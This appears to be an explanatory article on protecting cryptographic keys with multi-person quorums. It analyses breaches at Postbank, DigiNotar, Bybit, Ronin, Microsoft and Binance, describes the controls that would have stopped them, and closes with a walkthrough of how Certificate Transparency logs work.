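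Of the 12 million cards, eight to ten million were for people receiving social benefits. ITWeb's *Postbank to replace 12m bank cards after security breach* (2020) put the cost of replacing the cards at R1 billion, or roughly $58 million. That is about $5 per card and 18 times the amount stolen. PCI PIN likewise requires a company to replace a compromised key and every key encrypted under it or derived from it. Replacing only the master key would not have been enough, because the thieves might already have decrypted the keys encrypted under the old one.

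The main failure was a lack of split knowledge. PCI PIN allows a secret key to exist only in encrypted form, inside a secure device, or as separate components or shares, so it prohibits keeping a complete unencrypted key on paper. One person could copy the sheet and obtain the whole key. If the key had been split into components, dishonest custodians could still have combined them, but only if the group had access to every component.

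It is less clear how anyone printed the key, since an HSM should never output its master key unencrypted. The move between data centres may have provided an opportunity. HSMs at a new site need the same master key as those at the old one, so staff would have had a legitimate reason to take the components out of storage. Someone could then have combined them on an ordinary computer. Alternatively, Postbank may never have divided the key properly.

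Finextra's *Rogue Postbank employees steal master encryption key* reports that the theft went unnoticed for months. A PCI PIN assessment might not have uncovered it in time, because assessors normally visit only every two years and the last reported fraud came about 17 months after the key was exposed, even counting from July 2018.

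## Certificate authority keys and the DigiNotar compromise

A payment terminal that loads its keys remotely may rely on a single certificate authority (CA), but a web browser trusts many. By 2020, Let's Encrypt was issuing about 17 certificates a second, too fast for any group of card-holders to approve the signatures. CAs therefore use two levels of key and apply most of their human controls to the upper one.

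### Offline roots and online issuing keys

Officers rarely use a CA's offline root key, and only to certify the issuing keys (also called intermediates). The issuing keys stay in HSMs connected to the CA's servers, where software can use them at any time without anyone present.

Both kinds of key also sign certificate revocation lists (CRLs), which name certificates that the CA has cancelled before they expire. Industry rules require a CA to publish a new list at least once a year for its root and at least once a week, or every four days in some cases, for each issuing key. Officers can easily take a root key out of a safe once a year, but signing lists every week for several issuing keys would be tedious, so CAs leave that to software too.

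This division limits the damage from a theft. If someone steals an issuing key, the CA can use the root key to revoke the stolen key's certificate and certify a replacement. The rules require the revocation within seven days. Websites need new certificates, but browsers can keep the same root. If someone steals the root key, browser makers have to remove the root from their software, and every certificate beneath it stops working.

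A new root certificate can be valid for up to 25 years, but a website certificate for at most 200 days. The website limit falls to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. A website will then need about eight certificates a year, which will make CAs and their customers more dependent on automatic signing.

### What the industry's rules require

The main rules for web certificates are in the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*. The Forum is a voluntary organisation of CAs and makers of browsers and similar software, and its rules become binding when the software makers enforce them. Version 2.2.8 took effect in June 2026. The Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026) show that it was reviewing changes to version 2.2.9 by August.

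A CA that creates a root key must:

- prepare a script and follow it;
- generate the key inside a cryptographic module in a physically secure place, under multi-person control and split knowledge;
- have a qualified auditor witness the whole process, or record it on video;
- obtain an auditor's report on whether the CA followed its procedure and protected the key.

The auditor must write the report even if the CA chose to make a video. If the CA will run an issuing key itself, the script and the witness are only recommended, but multi-person control is still required.

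Key ceremonies at certificate authorities (CAs) have less outside scrutiny than those for the DNS root. The CA chooses and pays the auditor, all the key holders may be its own employees, and the rule on key generation does not require it to publish the script or the video.

Once the key exists, at least two people must take part in backing it up, storing it or recovering it. The root key may sign certificates only for the root itself, for other CAs, for the CA's own infrastructure and for the servers that report whether a certificate is still valid. For each signing, an authorised person must "deliberately issue a direct command", so that software cannot issue certificates from the root automatically, but the rule as written requires only one person to give that command.

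The CA/Browser Forum has left the sections on *m*-of-*n* control and private key activation blank, which means it has not yet decided whether to set a rule. Each CA can therefore choose its own quorum and how long a key stays active after the officers present their cards. DigiNotar's keys were vulnerable because of how long they stayed active.

The CA/Browser Forum has separate rules for networks. A 2020 version required CAs to keep root systems offline or "air-gapped from all other networks". The version that took effect in July 2025 defines air-gapped systems as physically and logically isolated from all other systems, but it also refers to root systems that are "Air-Gapped and otherwise".

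Automatic checks largely replace human approval for the keys that issue certificates. Before signing, the CA's software must confirm that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking them to make an agreed change to the website. An attacker who could divert internet traffic near the CA might fake the result, so the CA must repeat the check from at least four other locations, rising to five on 15 December 2026, each at least 500 km from the others. No more than one may disagree. This quorum of computers protects the decision about what to sign rather than access to the key.

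Since March 2026, for domains that use DNSSEC, CAs have also had to verify its signatures up to the DNS root key during these checks. Some web certificates therefore now depend partly on the root key ceremonies in El Segundo and Culpeper.

### Any CA can vouch for almost any domain

Multi-party control at one CA does not protect against weak controls at another. Nearly any trusted CA can certify nearly any domain, so an attacker who wants to impersonate a bank can target a CA with weaker controls than the bank's own.

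Each additional CA that browsers trust makes an attack easier, because an attacker needs to compromise only one, whereas requiring more members to take part in a quorum makes an attack harder. If browsers trusted 100 independent CAs, each with a 1% chance of a serious compromise in a given year, the chance of at least one such compromise that year would be 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%.

Domain owners can publish a DNS record, called a CAA record, that lists the CAs allowed to issue certificates for their domain. The Forum made checking these records compulsory in September 2017. The check prevents an honest CA from issuing a certificate by mistake, but an intruder who controls a CA's signing software can skip it. A root can also restrict an issuing key to certain domains. That works for a company that certifies only its own websites, but a CA that sells to the public must be able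 to certify any customer's domain.

### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a collaboration of Dutch notaries. It issued certificates for websites, legally binding electronic signatures and government services, including vehicle and property registration. Its CA servers and HSM were in a room with a hand scanner, a PIN pad and a pair of interlocking doors.

The intruder broke into DigiNotar's systems over the network. In *Black Tulip* (2012), Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues at the security company Fox-IT used about 400 disk images to reconstruct the attack for the Dutch government. DigiNotar had originally hired Fox-IT.

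On 17 June 2011 the intruder took over two public web servers that ran outdated software with known flaws. One server contained a password for a database in the office network, and the firewall allowed that server to connect to the database. By the end of June, the intruder could operate office computers remotely over the port used for encrypted web traffic. On 1 July they reached the part of the network that held the CA servers, but Fox-IT did not establish exactly how.

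All eight CA servers were soon compromised. In *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, Prins (2011) explains that the servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single username and password gave access to all of them. The password was weak enough for a program to guess. The investigated servers had no antivirus software, which could normally have detected the hacking tools found on them.

The intruder then spent more than a week learning to use the CA software. They crashed part of it on 2 July, searched its menus, wrote scripts in its specialised programming language and apparently reissued some old requests as an experiment. One script contained a phrase that was also found after a March 2011 break-in at Comodo, another CA, that had led to fraudulent certificates.

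On 10 July, the intruder created the first fraudulent certificate, for all Google subdomains. They created 283 certificates that day and another 124 on each of 18 and 20 July. These 531 certificates carried 53 names, including those of Skype, Facebook, the CIA, Mossad and the anonymity network Tor. Many of the names belonged to other CAs, but none of the 333 certificates that Fox-IT recovered was marked as able to sign further certificates.

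### How the intruder used keys locked in an HSM

The intruder did not need to steal a private key or a smartcard. Hoogstraaten and colleagues describe how the system normally worked, which shows why:

1. DigiNotar kept each CA's private key in an HSM that would not release it unencrypted.
2. An authorised employee activated the key by inserting a smartcard into the HSM and entering a PIN.
3. The key could then remain active, so that the CA software could use it automatically.
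4. The intruder gained administrator rights on the servers that ran this software and sent signing requests from there.
5. The HSM signed them, because they came from a server that was allowed to use an active key.

The evidence for the third step comes from certificate revocation lists (CRLs). Logs on five servers, excluding one used for tests, show that software automatically produced CRLs for 35 CAs. A CRL needs a signature from the CA's private key, so those keys must have been active when the software produced them.

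Some of these lists came from the server that held DigiNotar's root CAs. A root key should have been offline, but DigiNotar's was active and reachable through a compromised server. Fox-IT found no log entries for fraudulent certificates signed by the root, but it could not match seven serial numbers on that server to any certificate.

DigiNotar required two people to approve each customer's request and recorded their approval in a database. An employee in a separate room then processed the request and sent it to a CA server, which signed it automatically. The intruder started at the CA server, bypassing the two-person check, and signed 283 certificates on a Sunday without anyone's approval.

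A larger quorum of smartcards would not have prevented this, since employees would still have activated the key for normal business.

One of the compromised servers managed certificates for CCV, a company that handled electronic payments for shops. The intruder had installed password-cracking tools on the server, but DigiNotar reported that the smartcard for the CCV key had stayed in a vault throughout the intrusion, and the server's logs showed no automatic CRLs. This was the only CA that Fox-IT felt able to rule out as a source of fraudulent certificates, and Fox-IT relied on DigiNotar's word about the card to do so.

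Keeping a key inactive most of the time would give only partial protection. An intruder could leave a program on the server that waited until someone activated the key for a legitimate purpose, then added its own requests. Officers would need to inspect the server before each session or use a separate computer that the intruder could not reach.

### What Fox-IT could not establish

The figure of 531 is a minimum. The CA servers stored their logs on their own disks, where the intruder had administrator rights and had deleted or altered records. A suspicious entry could suggest misuse, but the absence of one did not rule it out. On 2 July, for example, someone switched off logging for about eight hours on the server that issued government certificates.

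Fox-IT could not recover 198 of the 531 certificates in the logs. It also found 236 serial numbers with no matching certificate, two of them on the government server. Some of those numbers belonged to fraudulent certificates, while others may have come from software errors or abandoned requests.

The HSM's logs could have settled some of these questions, but the HSM kept them only briefly and erased them whenever someone switched it off. Its manufacturer recommended sending copies to a separate server, but DigiNotar had not done so. The company also had no records of when employees inserted or removed smartcards. Even a paper register could have helped show which keys the intruder could not have used, provided that the HSM deactivated a key when someone removed its card.

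Hoogstraaten and colleagues also left open whether one card could activate several keys, and whether the system could restart and reactivate keys without anyone present. If it could, switching a server off overnight would have given little protection.

The intruder may have been able to make a certificate with the same serial number and dates as a genuine one, differing only in its public key, so nobody could be sure that a certificate from before the break-in was safe. Apart from CCV's, all certificates from the compromised servers became suspect because DigiNotar could not prove which ones were genuine.

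Several traces pointed to someone in Iran. The intruder usually hid behind other computers but once connected directly from an Iranian address, apparently by mistake, and corrected the error within seconds. The public report does not identify the person or establish whether they worked for a government.

### Forty days of silence

DigiNotar had a routine test that compared issued certificates with its business records, but the test had stopped working. When staff restored it on 19 July, they immediately found certificates that no customer had ordered.

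The CA server produced the last 124 certificates on 20 July, the morning after the discovery. DigiNotar said these were copies of the previous batch and that it had already taken steps to prevent their release, but the key was evidently still active. The company revoked 332 certificates in three batches by 27 July and hired an outside security firm.

On 28 July, staff learned that a computer in Iran had checked one of the fraudulent certificates. By the end of the month, they believed they had contained the intrusion, and they did not disclose it. But they had missed a certificate for Google because the intruder had removed its record from the CA's main database. Its serial number survived only in a deleted file that Fox-IT later recovered.

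An attacker began using this certificate on a large scale on 4 August. People in Iran who tried to reach Google arrived at an impostor site, where the attacker could capture passwords, read email and perhaps reset the victims' passwords for other services. Fox-IT thought the attacker had most likely planted false DNS answers, a forgery that DNSSEC is meant to detect.

Most victims' browsers gave no warning. A browser could check whether the false Google certificate was still valid by querying DigiNotar's status server. The server followed the standard of the time and returned "good" for any serial number that DigiNotar had not revoked, including numbers it had no record of. It returned "good" for the false certificate 654,313 times, to 298,140 IP addresses. About 95% of the addresses were in Iran, and most of those that Fox-IT sampled elsewhere belonged to services that hide a user's location.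 The number of people affected is less certain, because several can share an address and some older browsers never contacted the server.

Google's Chrome browser ran an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites. On 28 August, 40 days after DigiNotar discovered the break-in, a Gmail user in Iran posted Chrome's warning on a support forum. The German government's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, which contacted DigiNotar the next day. To revoke a certificate missing from its records, DigiNotar had to create another with the same serial number and revoke that one.

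Earlier disclosure could have helped a great deal. Browser makers would have had the 16 days between the discovery and the start of the mass attack to block DigiNotar's certificates. Removing the root would have blocked all of them, including the missing Google certificate, even if browser makers did not know about it.

### The end of DigiNotar

On 2 September Fox-IT's preliminary findings showed that the intruder had breached the server for government certificates. The Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar the next day, and the company's board gave operational control to a director acting for the state. Most browser makers that had not yet removed DigiNotar now did so. The company formally reported the intrusion to the police on 5 September, nearly seven weeks after discovering it.

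The telecoms regulator ended DigiNotar's registration for legally binding signatures on 14 September, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September, 23 days after the post on Google's forum.

Replacing the certificates took longer. Customers can depend on a CA so heavily that they must keep relying on it for weeks after they stop trusting it. The government did not finish revoking its own certificates until 28 September, and most of the remaining public ones lasted until 1 November. The Dutch tax administration was still using some after that, with extra safeguards. Fox-IT could not copy or examine two systems because the tax and customs service could not operate without them.

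### Which controls would have stopped the attack

No single failure explains the damage. The table matches each step with a control that could have prevented or limited it.

| Step | Weakness | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the web servers, 17 June | Outdated software | Prompt security updates |
| Reaching the office network, June | Stored password and a permissive firewall | Limited database rights and tighter firewall rules |
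| Reaching the CA servers, 1 July | Network routes from less secure areas | An air gap for roots and strict isolation for issuing systems |
| Taking over all eight servers, July | One weak administrator password | Separate accounts and a second login factor |
| Signing certificates, from 10 July | Active keys and automatic signing | Proof of approval for each request, checked outside the CA server |
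| Deleting records, July | Logs on the compromised servers | Copies on a separate log server |
| Escaping notice until 19 July | A broken routine test | An alarm if the test fails to run |
| Deceiving users, August | "Good" answers for unknown certificates | A list of known valid certificates |
| Continuing the attack until 29 August | No public warning | Immediate notice to browser makers |

The control on signing addresses the central problem most directly. DigiNotar already had two people approving each ordinary request, so it could have given each of them a smartcard to sign the requests they approved. A separate machine in front of the HSM could then have refused any request without two valid signatures. The intruder would also have had to deceive both approvers or take over their computers, and the staff would have had little extra work.

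A modern CA that signs 17 certificates a second cannot ask people to do this. It could instead have an independent machine repeat the domain checks and limit how many certificates a key can sign in an hour. A limit would not prevent the first false certificate, and a single one from DigiNotar was enough to attack hundreds of thousands of people.

DigiNotar could also have deactivated its keys when nobody was at work to approve requests. That would have stopped the intruder from issuing the 283 certificates on Sunday 10 July, including the one used in the mass attack. The intruder could have tried again on Monday, but someone would have been more likely to notice.

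The present rules address several of these weaknesses. The CA/Browser Forum adopted its first Baseline Requirements in November 2011, two months after DigiNotar's bankruptcy. In August 2012 it adopted a rule on how CAs respond to status requests for certificates they never issued, and it now prohibits nearly all CAs from answering "good" to these requests. An attacker who controls the victim's network may still be able to block the status request, and many browsers have accepted certificates when no answer arrived.

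CAs must also require multi-factor authentication for any account that can directly cause a certificate to be issued. This would have made the stolen password less useful, although an intruder who controls the server may not need to log in to the CA software. The rule on deliberate commands would keep software from issuing certificates with a root key, but it does not mention revocation lists. DigiNotar's root key was active because of revocation lists, so the rules on isolating root systems matter more here.

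Even if DigiNotar's routine test had worked, it might have missed the fraudulent Google certificate, because it relied on records that the intruder could delete. Chrome detected the fraud only because Google had built information about its own certificates into the browser. Most other domain owners had no comparable way to discover a false certificate until public certificate logs were introduced later.

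## Failures through deceived signers, false independence and stray keys

The intruder at DigiNotar bypassed the two people who approved certificates. Other attackers have obtained every signature the rules required, or used a copy of a key that no approval rule covered. Many of the best-documented cases involve cryptocurrency, where a thief can use a signature to take money within minutes and anyone can inspect the transactions.

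### The Bybit theft

Bybit kept some of its ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in a "cold" wallet, whose keys stay off the internet. A program on the blockchain controlled the wallet and released money only after enough people had signed, each with their own key. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, put the requirement at three or more signers. On 21 February 2025, the signers approved what they thought was a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet. Thieves received 401,347 ether and other assets, worth more than $1.4 billion. It was then the largest cryptocurrency theft on record.

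The signers used a website run by the wallet provider Safe. North Korean hackers had compromised a Safe developer's computer, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*. They apparently altered the website's code on 19 February, two days before the theft (Digital Money Box, *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*). The new code acted only on Bybit's wallets (Wilson Center, *The Bybit Heist*), so Safe's other customers had no reason to notice it. Investigators found no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*.

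According to the security company CertiK, the website displayed a legitimate transfer but sent different data to the hardware wallet, the small device that holds a signer's key. The transaction the signers approved replaced the program controlling the cold wallet with one written by the thieves, who could then empty the wallet without further approval from Bybit. All three signatures were valid, and the thieves did not need to steal a key.

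### Why more signers would not have helped

The low risks calculated earlier for a quorum apply only if its members fail independently. Bybit's signers read the same website, so one alteration to it deceived them all and would have deceived ten signers just as easily.

The signers had another source of information, because the hardware wallet had received the real transaction. An expert quoted by Communications of the ACM said they signed "blindly", without verifying the full details on the device. But a small screen may show a complicated instruction only as a hash or a long string of characters, which a signer can't check without something to compare it with.

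A useful check compares the transaction to be signed with what the organisation meant to do. Someone records the amount and destination before anybody opens the wallet software. Each signer then decodes the data that reached the hardware wallet, using a separate computer and a program from a different supplier. At Bybit, this could have revealed an instruction to replace the wallet's program where the signers expected a payment. Comparing hashes also works if someone calculates the expected hash from the intended transaction on a machine the attacker does not control. A hash copied from the compromised website would match the false transaction.

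One careful signer is often not enough, because an attacker can collect approvals from the others. Under an *m*-of-*n* rule, every possible quorum includes a careful signer only if at least *n* − *m* + 1 people check properly. That means three careful signers for a 3-of-5 rule and four for a 2-of-5 rule.

Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, used a 2-of-5 rule and lost about $285 million on 1 April 2026. According to the security company BlockSec, the thieves used phishing or misleading requests to get two members of its five-person Security Council to sign transactions that transferred control of the platform. They then listed a worthless token as collateral, inflated its price and withdrew real assets against it.

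The thieves used the signers' approvals some time after obtaining them. A Solana transaction normally expires about 90 seconds after signing, but Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* explains that the thieves used a feature that keeps it valid indefinitely. They could therefore collect approvals at different times and use them together. Drift changed the council's membership on 27 March, which should have made earlier approvals useless, but the thieves obtained new ones from the new council, according to the research firm Four Pillars. A short expiry time would have forced them to deceive both signers at nearly the same moment.

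### Ronin's nine keys

The signers at Bybit were separate people who relied on one website. At the Ronin bridge, the keys were less separate than they looked. The bridge moved assets between Ethereum and Ronin, a blockchain built for the game Axie Infinity. Nine computers called validators each had a key, and a withdrawal needed signatures from five of them.

On 23 March 2022 a thief forged two withdrawals from the Ronin network. Trend Micro's *Hacker Steals Over $600M in Crypto From Axie Infinity’s Ronin Network* (2022) puts the loss at 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, worth about $625 million in total. Nobody at Ronin noticed for six days. Ronin's *Community Alert* says that the company found the theft only after a user was unable to withdraw 5,000 ether.

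Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine validators. Axie DAO, the game's community organisation, ran another. In November 2021 Sky Mavis asked the DAO for help with a surge of users, and the DAO gave it permission to sign transactions on the DAO's behalf. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the arrangement ended in December but nobody revoked the permission. The thief got into Sky Mavis's systems through an employee, took control of its four validators and used the permission to obtain the fifth signature.

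### Counting parties instead of keys

Finding out how many independent parties a quorum requires starts with listing everyone who can make each key sign, including its official holder, the holder's employer, the computer's administrator and anyone with delegated permission. The next step is to group the keys that each party can use and find the smallest number of parties whose keys add up to the quorum.

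Even if the five Ronin validators outside Sky Mavis belonged to five different organisations, Sky Mavis and any one of them could approve a withdrawal, so the 5-of-9 rule required only two parties. Once the DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign for it, Sky Mavis could approve withdrawals alone.

After the theft, Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight of nine, as Fortune (2022) reported. By the same count, that would require Sky Mavis and four others, or Sky Mavis and three others if the old permission still existed. But it would also let Sky Mavis block every withdrawal alone, since the other five keys are not enough. Sky Mavis had chosen a threshold of five because some validators kept falling behind, according to answers reposted by ChainCatcher, and an 8-of-9 bridge stops as soon as two validators are offline. Giving Sky Mavis one key instead of four would have been a less disruptive way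 to make the original rule require five separate parties.

Even many separate owners can share a weakness. Chainflip, a service for exchanging assets between blockchains, divided its signing key among 150 validators and required 100 of them to sign. It also changed the key every three days, according to White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*. On 21 November 2026 a thief took about $12.6 million using valid signatures that the validators had never made together.

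Onchain Diary's *Chainflip* summarises the company's explanation. The day before the theft, the thief registered a new validator with the minimum deposit. It never joined the group that held the key, but it could connect to the computers that held its shares. A flaw in a third-party networking library then let the thief run code on those computers and copy the shares. The thief needed 100 shares but did not have to corrupt 100 operators, because the one flaw exposed enough of their machines. Changing the key every three days gave little protection, because the theft came only a day after the validator was registered.

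### Microsoft's key from 2016

Unlike Chainflip's thief, who had to collect many shares, the hackers who read US officials' email in 2023 had a complete key. Investigators could not find out where they got it.

When a user logs in to a cloud service, the provider's identity system signs an access token, a short statement of who the user is, so that the user does not have to enter a password for every page. The mail server accepts any token with a valid signature, so someone with the signing key can create tokens for other people without knowing their passwords.

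A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators linked to the Chinese government, did this from May 2023. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US body of officials and private experts, counted 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts among the victims in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board found that the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The group also reached the mailboxes of the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China.

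Microsoft created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when Microsoft stopped replacing them altogether after the manual process contributed to a major outage. The responsible teams received no automatic alerts about the age of active keys. If Microsoft had retired this key on schedule and its systems had rejected it, the copy would have been useless by 2023.

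The key was supposed to sign tokens only for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail. Microsoft later began to publish its consumer and business keys in one list, at customers' request, but did not properly update the software that told them apart. The business mail system therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. The two errors together gave the hackers access to almost any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service.

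How the key left Microsoft is unknown. The company investigated 46 hypotheses, including that the hackers had used a quantum computer and that an insider had stolen the key when it was created. In September 2023 it published its most probable explanation, that the key had ended up in a crash dump (a file that records a computer's memory when it fails) and that the hackers had found the file during an earlier break-in. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of such a file. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board this in November but did not correct the public statement until 12 March 2024.

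Storm-0558 had been inside Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021, using an engineer's account, but no direct evidence connects that intrusion to the key. Microsoft found no sign of a break-in at the signing system and considered an insider unlikely. It was still scanning its network for copies of the key when the Board finished its work, so nobody could say everywhere the key had been stored. The Board also could not rule out that other keys had been stolen.

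As with Postbank's printed master key, activation rules could not stop someone who had a copy. The hackers signed tokens on their own equipment and left traces only when they used the tokens. On 15 June, a month after the first known intrusion, the State Department noticed unusual access to its mail because it paid for detailed logs and had written its own alarm. Most victims had no such logs. After Microsoft disabled the key, any further attempt to use it had to come from the hackers, which helped investigators trace them.

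Microsoft responded with the Secure Future Initiative. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, wrote that he had seen "significant effort" to replace outdated technology and improve basic security. Joyce knew the case well from serving on the Board, but he wrote only weeks after its report, too early to judge the results.

### Signing services that obey the wrong person

In 2012, intruders got malicious programs signed with Adobe's code-signing key, which is used to show that software comes from Adobe. The key never left its HSM, as Adobe confirmed in a statement quoted in Security Affairs' *Adobe Code Signing Certificate used to sign malware, who to blame?*. The intruders took over a server used to build software and asked the signing service to sign the programs "via the standard protocol used for valid Adobe software", according to Adobe's account in SiliconANGLE (2012). Adobe announced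 that it would revoke the certificate on 4 October for everything signed after 10 July (US-CERT's *Adobe Releases Security Bulletin About Code Signing Certificate* (2012)).

The same weakness led to the theft of $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, more than four times the loss at Bybit. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, traces the final stage to a fake job interview in which a software engineer downloaded an infected assignment. The thieves used the infected computer to reach two others, stole credentials and sent requests to Binance's internal signing service. US agencies blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. Binance's *Security Incident Update* reported no evidence that any private key had leaked.

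A Binance service signs customers' withdrawals around the clock without human approval. The thieves began with ordinary payments and then switched to a faster method, which *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) reconstructs from public records. Since 2025, the owner of an Ethereum wallet has been able to sign an instruction that puts a program in charge of the wallet. The instruction must include the wallet's next transaction number, which the thieves could not predict because the wallet was so busy. They had the service sign fifty copies with consecutive numbers. One copy had the right number, and a few minutes later a single transaction removed about $2.53 billion.

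The wallet made millions of payments, too many for people to approve each one. But the service could have required human approval for any instruction to hand over the wallet, since such instructions are rare and easy for software to recognise. It could also have stopped paying once it reached an hourly limit and waited for two people to release more.

### Conditions for a meaningful quorum

A quorum protects a key only if it has independent people, independent devices, readable content and no other path to the key.

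Signers are independent if no single manager, company, administrator or court can direct enough of them to reach the threshold. Organisations need to check this again whenever someone changes jobs or receives a new permission. Ronin's signers stopped meeting this test in November 2021, although the number of keys and the threshold stayed the same.

Independent devices need different suppliers as well as different owners. In 2026 thieves stole at least $86 million from users of more than 300 Ledger hardware wallets, apparently all sold by one reseller. White's *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets* reports that researchers who opened affected devices found an added chip and antenna that captured and transmitted the users' secret recovery phrases. If five signers had bought their devices from that reseller, one criminal could have held all five keys. Under a 3-of-5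 rule, no supplier should provide more than two of the devices, so that tampering by one supplier can't expose enough keys to sign, and the group can still sign if all of that supplier's devices fail.

Content is readable if each signer can use equipment the requester does not control to see what the signature will do, and has the time and authority to refuse. A signer who faces fifty requests an hour will probably approve them by habit, so it helps to send signers only the few most important ones. Approvals should also expire quickly.

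The last condition covers everything that can bypass the signers: old copies, backups, automated services, forgotten permissions and administrators who can change the list of approvers. It also covers requests that change the rules. At Bybit and Drift, the signers gave up control of all later transactions by approving what looked like routine requests. An organisation can require more signatures for such changes than for payments, and delay them for a day or two so the other members can review them. Drift's three remaining council members might have used that time to stop the transfer.

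## How Certificate Transparency logs work

Even when every approval rule fails and a certificate authority (CA) signs a false certificate, browsers that enforce Certificate Transparency (CT) reject it unless it has signed promises from public logs to record it. An attacker therefore has to publish the certificate where the domain's real owner can find it. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* says that browsers and similar software should eventually "refuse to honor certificates that do not appear in a log". Today's browsers apply a slightly weaker test, because they check for the signed promise rather than the log entry itself.

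Logs check that each certificate leads back to a root they accept, which keeps out junk, but they record fraudulent certificates as well as genuine ones. A log entry is therefore evidence of what a CA did, but not of whether the domain's owner agreed to it.

### From pre-certificate to monitor

Suppose that a CA has confirmed that an applicant controls example.com.

1. **Pre-certificate.** The CA signs a draft with the contents of the future certificate, plus a marker that makes browsers reject it.
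2. **Submission.** The CA's software sends the draft to two or more logs.
3. **Signed timestamp.** Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). This names the log, gives the time and commits the operator to publishing the entry within a fixed period, called the maximum merge delay.
4. **Certificate.** The CA removes the marker, inserts the SCTs and signs the final certificate.
5. **Browser check.** The website sends the certificate to each visitor. The browser checks the CA's signature, then checks the SCTs using a list of log keys it already has.
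6. **Monitoring.** A monitor, which is a program that downloads new log entries, finds the name example.com and alerts the domain's owner. An owner who did not request the certificate can ask the CA to revoke it.

The draft is necessary because the SCTs are part of the data the CA signs, so the CA cannot add them afterwards. Under the original standard, RFC 6962, signing a false pre-certificate counts as mis-issuance even if the CA never completes the certificate. A web server can also send SCTs separately, but Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* advises CAs to embed them because most servers do not support sending them separately.

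The browser does not contact the logs, so CT does not delay connections. The check for the entry in the log happens later, and another party usually does it.

Honest logs with a merge delay of 24 hours would have exposed DigiNotar's false Google certificate within a day instead of seven weeks.

The logs also let outsiders measure certificate use across the web. On 3 December 2026, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting CA keys on P-256, an elliptic curve whose security had come into doubt. In *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, Hurst (2026) found 340 affected CA certificates in a database that CAs maintain for browser makers, but this count did not show how many websites depended on them. Hurst then used log entries to estimate that 23% of unexpired certificates depended on the affected CA certificates,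 close to Google's figure of 25%.

### A tree of eight certificates

A log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, a structure that combines many hashes into one. For example, a log might hold eight certificates with hashes A to H. It hashes A and B together to get AB, does the same for the other pairs, and keeps combining the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains.

```
                  Root
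             /            \
        ABCD                EFGH
       /    \              /    \
     AB      CD          EF      GH
    /  \    /  \        /  \    /  \
   A    B  C    D      E    F  G    H
```

Changing one character in any certificate changes its hash and every hash above it in the tree, including the root. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries and the time. This signed tree head commits the operator to the complete contents of the log at that moment.

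Now suppose someone wants proof that the third certificate is in the tree. The log supplies three hashes, D, AB and EFGH. The person checking:

- hashes the certificate to get C;
- combines C with D to get CD;
- combines AB with CD to get ABCD;
- combines ABCD with EFGH and compares the result with the signed root.

If the results match, the certificate is in the tree. To fake the proof for a missing certificate, the operator would have to find different data that produced the same hash. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256, the hash function that logs use.

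Before hashing, the log puts a byte of value 0 in front of each entry and a byte of value 1 in front of each pair of hashes. Without these bytes, someone could join a pair of hashes and present the result as an entry in the log.

Doubling the number of certificates adds only one hash to the proof. A tree with 30 levels of pairing can hold 2<sup>30</sup> entries, about 1.07 billion, so a proof for a log of a billion certificates needs about 30 hashes. At 32 bytes each, 30 hashes take up 960 bytes.

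### Showing that nothing has disappeared

An inclusion proof shows that a log's tree contained a particular certificate at a particular time. A consistency proof shows that a later tree contains everything in an earlier one, in the same order.

Suppose a monitor saved the tree head when the log had six entries and its root was the hash of ABCD and EF. The log now has eight entries, and it supplies ABCD, EF and GH as proof. The monitor first combines ABCD with EF, which should give the old root. It then combines EF with GH to get EFGH, and ABCD with EFGH, which should give the new root.

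If the operator had removed or altered the third certificate, ABCD would be different and could not produce the old root. Anyone who kept an old tree head can therefore detect a deletion, a safeguard that DigiNotar's own logs lacked.

### How a log operator could cheat

A log operator cannot create a false certificate without a CA's signature, but a dishonest operator can help hide one. The simplest way is to issue a signed certificate timestamp (SCT) and never add the certificate to the log. The victim's browser accepts the certificate because the SCT has a valid signature, but monitors cannot find it in the log.

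Someone who stole a log's signing key could do the same without the operator's knowledge. Feisty Duck, which publishes a security newsletter, reported in May 2020 that the private key of a log run by the CA DigiCert had been compromised. An attacker who broke the signature algorithm could also do it. RFC 6962 allows logs to sign with either RSA or P-256. Google's December announcement about P-256 covers CA keys but doesn't mention log keys.

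*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2013), published as RFC 6962, explains that anyone who has seen an SCT can later demand proof that the log included the certificate as promised. If the log cannot provide it, that is evidence of incorrect operation.

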